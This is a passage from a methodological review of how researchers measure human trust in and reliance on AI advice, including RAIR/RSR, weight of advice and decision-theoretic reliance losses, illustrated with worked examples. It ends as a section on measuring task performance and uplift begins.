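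Researchers cannot avoid the problem simply by observing behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) questions how well behaviour can stand in for trust. The tenant, for example, may sign because she has run out of time, not because she trusts the AI. People can be poor judges of themselves. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies and found a correlation of only 0.055 between how much people thought they knew about AI and how well they did on a test. But trust is an attitude, and a person's own report is the natural place to start measuring an attitude, whereas a test can check knowledge. The finding is therefore a better reason to doubt someone who says "I know when to trust AI" than someone who says "I trust this one".

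## Measuring reliance from decisions

Unlike trust, reliance is something people do, so researchers can observe it instead of asking about it. But people often agree with an AI without relying on it. If an AI marks a fracture on an X-ray and the doctor reports a fracture, she may have followed the AI or seen the break herself. To tell the difference, most researchers ask people for their own answer before showing them any advice.

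### Answer, advice, answer again

The judge-adviser procedure comes from research on how people take advice from other people, in which the "judge" makes the decision and the "adviser" only makes a recommendation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. Participants read a profile of someone, make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Next they see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and have to identify the features the AI highlighted, to make sure they read the explanation. They then make a final prediction and rate their confidence again.

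Some measures of reliance need only the first answer, the advice and the final answer, whether or not any of them is correct. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all final answers

switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI's / first answers that differed from the AI's

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

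weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who values a house at £200,000, sees an AI's estimate of £300,000 and settles on £250,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. An average of 0.5 across many people is harder to interpret, because everyone may have moved halfway, or half may have adopted the advice while the others ignored it.

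To judge whether people were right to follow the advice, researchers also need to know the correct answers. Overreliance then means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that many researchers now use, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

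RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

RSR = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Someone with a RAIR of 1 accepts every correction from the AI, and someone with an RSR of 1 never gives up a right answer because of the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because if a person then keeps her answer, researchers can't tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

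### Two people and a hundred reviews

Suppose Ana and Ben each have to decide whether 100 hotel reviews are real or fake. On their first attempt both get the same 60 right. The AI gets 80 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 48 | 12 |
| First answer wrong | 32 | 8 |

Ana and Ben agree with the AI on 56 of the 100 reviews before seeing any advice. If either of them ignored the AI completely, their agreement fraction would still be 56%, which a reader could mistake for moderate reliance. Only the other 44 reviews can show whether the advice changes anyone's mind.

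Ana always follows the AI. Ben switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the 32 reviews where only the AI is right, and on 3 of the 12 where only he is right.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 100% | 79% |
| Switch fraction | 100% | 52% |
| RAIR | 1 | 0.625 |
| RSR | 0 | 0.75 |
| Final answers right | 80 | 77 |

Most people would say that Ben relies on the AI more appropriately. When he disagrees with it, he accepts 63% of its right advice but only 25% of its wrong advice, while Ana accepts everything. Yet Ana gets more reviews right. The formula for the final score explains why:

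right answers = 48 + 32 × RAIR + 12 × RSR

The AI is right in most of the disagreements, so a gain in RAIR adds almost three times as many right answers as an equal gain in RSR. Ben keeps 9 right answers that Ana gives up, but he rejects 12 of the AI's corrections that she accepts.

These weights depend on which cases the researchers choose. If the AI were right on only 50 of the 100 reviews, the formula would be 30 + 20 × RAIR + 30 × RSR. With the same habits, Ana would now score 50 and Ben 65.

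In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half, which gave them enough wrong advice to study. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it. RAIR was 30% without these explanations and 39% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR was 72% without them and 69% with them, which was not a significant difference.

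Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did not simply make people follow the AI more often, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. The argument is weak because their data are compatible with a fall in RSR of about 10 points, as large as the rise in RAIR. The selection of cases also affects what the result means in practice. If people kept the same habits when the AI was right 86% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, they would get about 64% of reviews right without explanations and 68% with them, compared with 86% for someone who always followed the AI. People would probably follow a more accurate AI more often, but with these habits their main problem would be relying on it too little.

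A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score, even if they cannot tell good advice from bad. The paper warns against reading the gain as a sign that they can.

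### How often people follow and how well they choose

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, this suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much.

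The framework avoids this by treating reliance as a probability, without regard to whether each piece of advice later turns out to be right:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ first answer)

Ana's γ is 1 and Ben's is 23/44, or 0.52. In yes-or-no tasks, γ is the switch fraction. Guo and colleagues add a way to work out how high γ should be, by asking what a perfectly rational person would do with the same information.

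Suppose the AI is better at judging long reviews than short ones. Of the 44 disagreements, 30 concern long reviews, and the AI is right on 27 of them. The other 14 concern short reviews, and the AI is right on only 5. A rational person who knew these odds would follow the AI on long reviews and keep her own answer on short ones. She would get 48 + 27 + 9 = 84 reviews right, with a γ of 30/44, or 0.68. By this standard, Ana overrelies on the AI and Ben underrelies on it.

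The framework then compares four scores:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the best score from always following the AI or always following one's own first answer. Here it is 80.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the best expected score from choosing case by case with all the available information. Here it is 84.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best expected score for someone who has to follow the AI as often as the real participant did, but chooses the cases rationally.
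- Behavioural performance, B, is the participant's actual score.

The gap between R and B splits into two losses, which Guo and colleagues express as multiples of what a rational person could gain by using both sources:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Ben followed the AI in 23 disagreements. A rational person who could follow it in only 23 would have chosen disagreements about long reviews, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and could have expected to score 78.4.

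| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score, B | 80 | 77 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ | 80 | 78.4 |
| Reliance loss | (84 − 80) / 4 = 1.00 | (84 − 78.4) / 4 = 1.40 |
| Discrimination loss | (80 − 80) / 4 = 0 | (78.4 − 77) / 4 = 0.35 |

Ben gets seven fewer answers right than the benchmark. He loses 5.6 of these by following the AI too rarely and 1.4 by following it on the wrong reviews, so telling him how accurate the AI is would probably help him more than explaining each verdict. Ana follows the AI every time, so her discrimination loss is zero whether or not she can recognise bad advice.

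If the reviews gave no clue about when the AI was likely to be wrong, the rational choice would be to follow it every time. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, and good judgement could not help a person beat the AI. Guo and colleagues found something close to this when they reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), which also used hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained very little from adding the participants' answers to the AI's, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

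Their reanalysis of Bansal and colleagues (2021) attributes a well-known result to a different cause. People answered multiple-choice questions from an American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. In the four conditions, the AI gave no explanation, explained its first choice, explained its top two choices, or explained one or two choices depending on its confidence. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations produced no detectable further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much.

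Guo and colleagues found that people in all four conditions followed the AI more often than a rational person would have, but this reduced their performance very little. The mis-reliant benchmark was close to the rational benchmark in every condition, so nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Making people generally more sceptical would therefore have achieved little. They needed help recognising which questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

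This conclusion depends on estimating how well a rational person could have done, which is hard when every question is different. The main method takes the odds from the same decisions it evaluates, so it may assume the rational person has hindsight. At the extreme, a rational person in the hotel example would know exactly in which disagreements the AI was right and would score 92. Ben's loss from poor discrimination would then grow from 1.4 answers to 6, even though his decisions were the same. Guo and colleagues repeated their analyses with a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, and reached the same conclusions. That makes the finding more credible, but researchers who use the framework should report the results of both methods.

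### Three names for the same decision

Researchers do not agree on what to count as overreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that used people's decisions to measure appropriate reliance. They found three competing views. Ten studies used the "traditional" view, based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues (2023), based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

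A first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. The last column of this table adds Ben's 100 reviews:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance | 0 |
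| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 |
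| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 48 |

When Ben gives up a wrong answer for right advice, one view calls it appropriate reliance and another calls it beneficial overreliance. The numbers differ as much as the names. On the traditional view Ben overrelied 11 times out of the 20 occasions when the AI was wrong, or 55%. On the appropriateness view he did so in 3 cases out of 12, or 25%. An appendix to the review divides the same 3 cases by all 44 disagreements, which gives 7%. Three papers could report any of these figures as Ben's overreliance, and none would have made an arithmetical mistake. (The same appendix prints the weight of advice upside down, so researchers should check its formulas before copying them.)

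The eight reviews on which Ben and the AI were both wrong account for most of the difference. Schemmer and colleagues reasonably leave them out because the AI did not change Ben's answer. But agreement can still do harm, as when a doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis stops looking because an AI confirms it. The confidence ratings in the judge-adviser procedure can help detect this effect. If people become much surer of wrong answers after the AI agrees with them, the advice has affected them even though RAIR and RSR have not changed.

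*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) sets out the odds ratios that followers of the dominance view use to summarise the outcomes. The ratio for "automation bias" compares the odds that people give up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds that they keep it, and a value above 1 means that the AI tends to mislead them. Ben's ratio is (3/97) / (9/91), or 0.31. Ana's is infinite, because she never keeps a right answer against the AI's advice. Ben again does better on this measure, although his score is lower than Ana's.

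Raees and Papangelis also found that 13 of the 22 studies measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance as such. Someone who ignored the AI completely would look ideal in a trial that reports only overreliance. They would have an RSR of 1 and never give up a right answer, but would get only 60 reviews right.

The review calls for standard measures. Until researchers agree on some, they could publish the eight counts for each group, as in the last column of the table. Readers could then calculate whichever measure they prefer, although calculating Guo and colleagues' losses would also require the details of each case.

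### What the first answer changes

Of the 22 studies, 20 asked for a first answer in at least one experiment, and four showed the advice together with the question. Asking for a first answer may change how people use the advice. Someone who has already worked through a case is better prepared to spot a bad recommendation than someone who sees the recommendation at once. Guo and colleagues mention techniques that force people to think as a possible remedy for those who don't bother to weigh the advice. An experiment that uses such a technique on everyone may reduce the overreliance it is meant to measure.

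Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn of the opposite risk, that people may stick too closely to an answer they have already given. They also note that many real decisions don't begin with an independent human judgement. If a loan officer sees the AI's recommendation as soon as she opens a file, an experiment in which participants answer before seeing the recommendation tests a way of working that she doesn't use.

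Fogliato and colleagues (2021) compared the two procedures. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and either saw the AI's prediction from the start or made their own prediction first. Accuracy did not clearly differ. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the rational one but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. The procedure used to measure reliance may therefore have changed it, while leaving accuracy much the same.

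Small variations can matter too. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their first answer. This saved time, and in a pilot with ten students nobody had changed an answer that the AI agreed with. But participants learned the rule, so they could tell whether the AI agreed with them by whether any advice appeared. The experiment could still measure switching, but people's reactions to an adviser that only contradicts them may not carry over to one that often agrees.

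Schoeffer and colleagues show that, in yes-or-no tasks, researchers who don't collect a first answer can still work out how often people followed or rejected right and wrong advice. They need only know how often the AI was right, how often people followed it and how often their final answers were right. For Ben these figures are 80%, 79% and 77%, so he followed right advice in (80 + 79 + 77 − 100) / 2, or 68%, of cases. He therefore followed wrong advice in 11% of cases, rejected wrong advice in 9% and rejected right advice in 12%.

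The same arithmetic limits how often people can disagree with a good AI and still improve on it. To beat an AI that is right 80% of the time, they have to follow more than 60% of its advice, however well they choose which advice to reject. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they have to follow more than 80%. The method cannot show what people would have answered alone, so it cannot be used to calculate RAIR or RSR.

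A randomised trial can measure how much answering before seeing advice distorts reliance. Researchers could assign some people to answer first and others to see the advice immediately, then compare their final answers. A third group could answer every question twice without advice, since some people change their minds on a second look. If 5% of this group's answers change, not every switch in the answer-first group is a sign of reliance.

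### When there is no advice to accept

The judge-adviser procedure suits a system that gives one answer to one question. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that it fails for chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs may get arguments for both options and no recommendation. She may accept one of the arguments but reject its conclusion, or act on a question the chatbot raised in passing. After 20 messages it is hard to say which ideas were hers, and her question may have no correct answer.

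Some proposed measures track how much of a chatbot's output people use. One is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. If someone changes 10 words of a chatbot's 200-word letter, the distance is about 5% of the letter's length. Researchers can also compare the meaning of sentences or paragraphs, which picks up ideas that people have reworded, and repeat the comparison after each message to see when the chatbot's suggestions enter the draft. These measures are better at showing how much people adopted than whether they were right to adopt it, because a person may leave the other 190 words unchanged either because she checked them or because she never read them.

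Checking is therefore worth measuring separately, for example by recording whether people open the sources a chatbot cites or look for the answer elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using chatbots to find information, some participants rarely checked an answer while others were sceptical whatever the circumstances. A count of checks also needs interpretation, because people sometimes check one AI's answer by asking another, which may make the same mistake.

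Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest planting errors in a chatbot's answers and comparing how often people accept claims with how often the claims are true. This is the most direct way to measure overreliance in conversation, because the researchers know which claims are false. It has some of the same problems as scripted advice, because the researchers also choose how many errors to plant and how easy those errors are to spot. A control group that sees the same answers without the errors would show how many people make the same mistakes unprompted.

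When the value of advice only becomes clear later, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome. Someone who relied on a chatbot would count as relying appropriately if she achieved what she wanted, and as overrelying if she did not. This makes the label depend partly on luck. A person who takes sensible advice to accept a job would count as overreliant if the company went bankrupt a month later, but as relying appropriately if the advice was reckless and happened to turn out well. Outcomes are therefore a poor basis for classifying one person's decision, though they are sound for comparing large randomised groups, because luck should roughly balance between them.

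Many current experiments keep the before-and-after comparison but use decisions that have no correct answer. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that an expert had recommended, talked to an AI assistant and then decided again. The assistant argued that the budget was too high but never told anyone to reject it. The researchers counted a switch from approval to rejection as following the assistant, and separately measured how much participants' confidence in the expert changed. Such a switch is evidence of influence, but without a correct answer researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the assistant too much.

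*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) also deals with decisions that have several defensible answers. It treats people's opinion of the AI, their awareness of its influence and the change in their decisions as three separate outcomes. This is sensible because people can change a decision without thinking better of the AI or noticing its influence.

Other researchers ask people about reliance when they cannot observe it in decisions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks. Only the chatbot uses AI, and the comparison involves no separate recommendations that people could accept or reject. The study therefore measures "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to rely on the system for later decisions. The name is accurate, but the measure is closer to a trust questionnaire than to a record of what people did.

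## Whether trust scores predict reliance

If a trust questionnaire measures trust, and people act on their trust, then people with higher scores should follow the AI more often. This is a loose test of convergent validity, because an attitude and a behaviour could diverge even if both were measured perfectly. Published correlations between trust scores and reliance range from below zero to 0.95, largely because researchers have correlated different things.

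### Relying on an AI without trusting it

A tenant with a lease to sign might rely on a chatbot she distrusts because she has no time or money for a lawyer. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) uses the phrase "reliance without trust" for such cases. People may also accept a chatbot's wording for an email because a mistake wouldn't matter, or let it write a draft because correcting one is quicker than starting from scratch. They will also agree with advice that matches what they already thought, however little they trust the chatbot.

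People may trust a chatbot and still ignore it because they trust themselves more. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports experiments in which people could use an automated aid while managing a simulated warehouse or looking for hostile ships. They used the aid more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A person who rates her trust at 8 and her self-confidence at 9 may therefore use an aid less than someone whose ratings are 5 and 2.

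Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found a social reason for trust and reliance to diverge. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who also compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but often used it because it was always available ("If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said) and private.

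Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Their interviews cannot establish this, partly because they covered only eight students, who described their own reliance. Also, low trust and high reliance across a group are compatible with any correlation between the two among its members. All eight students might use AI often, and those who distrust it least might still use it most.

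### Why one correlation is 0.15 and another 0.95

Patton also collected 25 correlations from earlier studies between people's trust ratings and how often they used automation or agreed with it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from an experiment with six people and is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.97. Five of the 25 came from a single study. The studies concerned automation in general, so the average may not hold for chatbots.

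Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, again found a low average correlation between trust and dependence across people. They also looked at experiments that varied the automation's accuracy, in which better accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. Improving a system can therefore increase both trust and reliance, even if a person's trust score only weakly predicts how much that person will rely on it.

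*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports much higher correlations. In its first experiment, 60 laypeople answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with help from a simulated AI. Each person worked through 30 problems. After each one, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When a person's first answer to the next problem differed from the AI's, Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether the person switched to the AI's answer. Across two versions of the science task and the diagnosis task, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

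People rated their trust before making the next decision, so that decision cannot have influenced the rating. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions at each trust level, calculated how often people switched at that level, and correlated the levels with the switching rates, rather than correlating each person's trust with that person's behaviour. This pooling averages away most of the variation between individual decisions.

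Suppose people switch 20% of the time when their trust is 0, 25% when it is 1, and so on up to 70% when it is 10. The correlation between trust levels and switching rates is 1. If every level is equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only 0.32. A correlation of 0.95 across trust levels can therefore occur when the relationship between trust and individual decisions is modest.

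Even if trust scores strongly predicted reliance, they would not measure whether that reliance was appropriate. When the doctors' trust was higher, they accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses but rejected fewer of its right ones. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower, and rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

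The scores were still useful for deciding when to help. In a later experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI explain its answer only when a person's trust had fallen to 4 or below. On those occasions, people's rejection of correct advice fell by 13% to 31%.

### A reversal that the data cannot produce

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) calculated the correlation between trust and reliance across people. In the study, 208 crowd workers each assessed eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. They saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two evidence documents. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research". Afterwards they rated ten statements about the AI, which gave their trust scores. People with higher scores used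 the AI's verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.425, so trust accounted for 18% of the variation in how often people used them.

The paper also reports that the correlation was negative within all three groups, at −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. The overall correlation can still be positive if one group had far more trust than another and also used the AI far more.

The three groups barely differed. Their average trust scores were 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used the AI's verdict for 52%, 58% and 54% of claims. Differences this small can add only about 0.01 to the overall correlation. If the three negative correlations were right, the overall correlation would be about −0.28.

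The most likely explanation is a reporting mistake. The 0.425 is probably correct, because it matches the regression result printed next to it. The three negative group figures probably belong to the analysis of evidence use, because they average −0.29, the same correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the evidence documents. A negative correlation would make sense there, since people who distrust an AI have more reason to check its sources.

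Another doubt about the 0.425 is that participants rated their trust after making all eight decisions, so those who had often used the AI's verdicts may have reported high trust to justify having done so.

The same doubt applies to *Personalized to Persuade*, the experiment in which an assistant argued against an expert's budget. After making their final decision, its 407 participants rated their emotional trust in the assistant and their trust in its competence. Competence trust predicted following the assistant (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04), but emotional trust was not a significant predictor. This is weak evidence that competence trust matters more. The two kinds of trust correlated at about 0.77, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the effects may not differ just because only one was significant.

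People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed the assistant more often. They may have had other reasons to follow it, such as being used to chatbots. A characteristic that lowers trust while raising reliance will weaken the correlation between the two.

### One questionnaire with two names

Jingyi Sun (2026), one of Warren's co-authors, reprints a later version of the fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July. The thesis reports the same 208 participants, the same correlation of 0.425 and the same three negative figures. But it says the ten statements essentially measure "subjective reliance", whereas the January version calls them a measure of trust.

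The ten statements measure two things, so neither name fits all of them. Six are about whether the AI is competent, honest and well-intentioned, so they measure perceived trustworthiness. The other four are about whether the person would depend on the AI, for example by acting on its information, so they are close to a self-report of reliance, or at least of willingness to rely.

The meaning of the 0.425 correlation depends on which name fits the questionnaire. If the questionnaire measures trust, the correlation is reasonable evidence that an attitude goes with a behaviour. If it measures how much people think they rely on the AI, the correlation suggests that they describe their own behaviour only moderately well, a few minutes after the event. Someone reviewing research on trust might also include the January version and miss the thesis, or find both and count the same people twice.

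Reporting the correlation separately for the four statements about acting on the AI's information and for the other six would show which set produced most of it. If the four did, the correlation would mainly show that people who say they would act on the AI's information tend to do so. That is useful to know, but it is weak evidence that believing the AI is honest or competent makes people rely on it.

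Researchers also call some behaviour "trust". *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses how often drivers agreed with an automated car, and how often they switched, as measures of "behavioral" trust. Drivers' trust ratings changed with the car's accuracy. Their behaviour did not change significantly with accuracy, but it did depend on whether they were in a condition meant to create too much trust or too little. The ratings and the behavioural measures evidently measured different things. Researchers who define agreement as trust cannot then use it to test whether trust leads to agreement.

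People's trust in an AI is also hard to infer from their behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from people's interactions with the AI, and none accurately identified the moments when trust was high or low.

When researchers measure both trust and reliance with ratings, they may overestimate how closely the two are related. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), participants rated how much they trusted an automated system and how much they had relied on it. The typical reliance rating rose steadily with the trust rating. Some of that rise may reflect a habit of giving high or low ratings to everything, the problem Campbell and Fiske found when schoolchildren rated their classmates.

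### How random error weakens a correlation

A correlation can also be weak because the measures are noisy. Random error spreads out the trust scores and the reliance scores without making them rise and fall together. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust scores × reliability of reliance scores)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.6, the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the measure of reliance has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.34. More participants would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.6.

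Measures of reliance often have low reliability because people make only a few decisions, and each one depends heavily on the case. For example, someone may reject the AI's verdict on tea bags because she read about them last week. If any two of a person's decisions correlate at 0.08, Cronbach's alpha is 0.41 for eight decisions and 0.74 for 32. Asking for 32 decisions instead of eight would therefore raise the observed correlation with trust from 0.34 to 0.46. *Personalized to Persuade* used a single decision about one budget, so random error may have hidden much of any relationship with trust.

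Researchers can also correct an observed correlation for noise by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the 0.425 from the fact-checking study would become 0.75, and Patton's average of 0.15 would become 0.27. These reliabilities are only illustrative, but they suggest that the relationship in the fact-checking study could be strong after correcting for noise, and that noise probably does not fully explain Patton's low average. The correction does not help if the questionnaire measures the wrong construct, and it can mislead if the errors in the two measures are related, as when the same rating habit affects both.

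Trust scores may fail to predict reliance because they measure trust poorly, even if trust does guide behaviour. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compares the trust ratings people gave during a task with their answers to a trust questionnaire afterwards. The two correlated at 0.40 for people working with a robot, but at −0.11 for people working with an AI. Judging by the p-values, each group had only about 30 people, so the true correlation for the AI group could be between about −0.45 and 0.25. Even 0.25 would be low for two measures of the same attitude.

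### Choosing the main measure

If trust scores correlate only weakly with reliance, researchers cannot use them to identify who will rely on an AI. The questionnaire may still measure trust, and trust may still affect reliance. The correlation could be weak because people had no alternative to the AI, trusted themselves more than the AI, or made too few decisions for the study to measure their reliance well.

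*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman, 2020) was an early warning against using ratings in place of behaviour. In its experiments, ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people performed when they made decisions with the AI's help. Results on a task researchers often used to test explanations, in which people predict what the AI will decide, did not predict this performance either.

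Trials compare groups, so a correlation between trust and reliance among individuals is not enough to justify using trust scores as a substitute for reliance. Suppose a friendlier tone raises everyone's trust in a chatbot by one point but changes nobody's reliance. Trust and reliance could still correlate at 0.5 within each group, because people who trusted the chatbot more would still tend to rely on it more. Researchers who inferred greater reliance from the rise in trust would be wrong. To justify the substitution, they would need evidence from many trials that treatments which change trust also change reliance by a predictable amount. Patton and Wickens found that trust responds to accuracy twice as fast as reliance does, which suggests that the two effects can differ considerably in size.

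The main measure should therefore follow from the question:

| Question | Main measure | What trust scores can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new design change people's attitude to the AI? | Trust questionnaire | They are the result |
| Does a warning stop people following wrong advice? | Decisions after wrong advice and after right advice | A possible reason for the change |
| Will people use the AI when they don't have to? | How often they choose to use it | A partial explanation, alongside self-confidence |
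| Do people check what the AI tells them? | Sources they open and facts they look up | A sign of who may be checking too little |

A trust questionnaire could not show whether the warning had helped, because a fall in trust would look the same whether people had become more discerning or just more suspicious.

To find out whether trust explains a change in reliance, researchers should measure trust after the treatment but before the decision. Asking about trust may make people more cautious, so researchers could ask only a random half of each group and check whether the other half behaves differently. Even then, whatever changed people's trust may also have changed their reliance directly. An explanation, for example, can make an AI seem more competent and also give people a reason, unrelated to trust, to accept its answer.

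## Measuring task performance and uplift

Measures of trust and reliance describe how people treat an AI, whereas human uplift studies test whether it helps them do a task better. "Better" could mean that more people finish the task, or that they make fewer mistakes, take less time or produce higher-quality work. AI can improve one of these outcomes and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

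Two biology studies from 2026 show how much the choice matters. Both compared novices given leading AI models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. In one, AI more than tripled the share of correct answers, but in the other, slightly fewer people finished the main set of tasks with AI than without it.

### Turning ability into a score

A trial might give people with no experience one day to build an online shop. Researchers could score the results in five ways:

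| Outcome | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Whether the shop can take an order by 5 pm | How close the others came |
| Accuracy | How many of 50 prices are right | Whether the shop works |
| Time | Hours until the first order goes through | People who never get that far |
| Quality rating | A web designer's mark out of 20 | Faults the designer doesn't notice |
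| Intermediate steps | How many of eight stages each person finishes | Whether the early stages ever lead to a working shop |

If AI takes everyone from the second stage to the seventh, the count of stages rises by five but the completion rate stays at zero. Completion is easier to interpret, since a shop that can't take orders has little use. But the count of stages is more informative if people could finish with another day's work or a little help.

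A measure can fail by covering too little of the construct, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. For example, price accuracy covers only part of the ability to build a shop. A measure can also pick up something outside the construct, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. For example, the web designer might give a high mark for elegant product descriptions even though the payment page is broken.

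A score can rise because an answer is better written, even if its content is no better. Language models make this more likely because they write fluently whether or not they are right. Suppose a grader gives a written plan up to 15 points for content and 5 for clarity. An AI that raises clarity from 1 to 4 and does nothing for content adds 3 points, and the researchers may report that people planned better. Hiding from the grader which group each plan came from doesn't prevent this, because clearer writing still earns more points. Automated graders raise similar doubts. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their own grader's accuracy needs more rigorous study. Researchers can at least report content and presentation separately, or have someone rewrite every answer in the same plain style before grading.

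Whether the AI's own contribution should count depends on the construct. In a study of misuse, researchers want to know what a person and an AI can do together, so a correct answer copied from the AI counts as uplift. In a study of learning, a copied answer doesn't show what the student has learned, which is the same problem as leaving the chatbot open during the fractions exercise. Liu, Sweet and colleagues draw the same distinction in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In their randomised trial with 2,379 students at an American university, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when sections of the same course were compared. Across all courses the fall was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

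### Eight weeks in a laboratory

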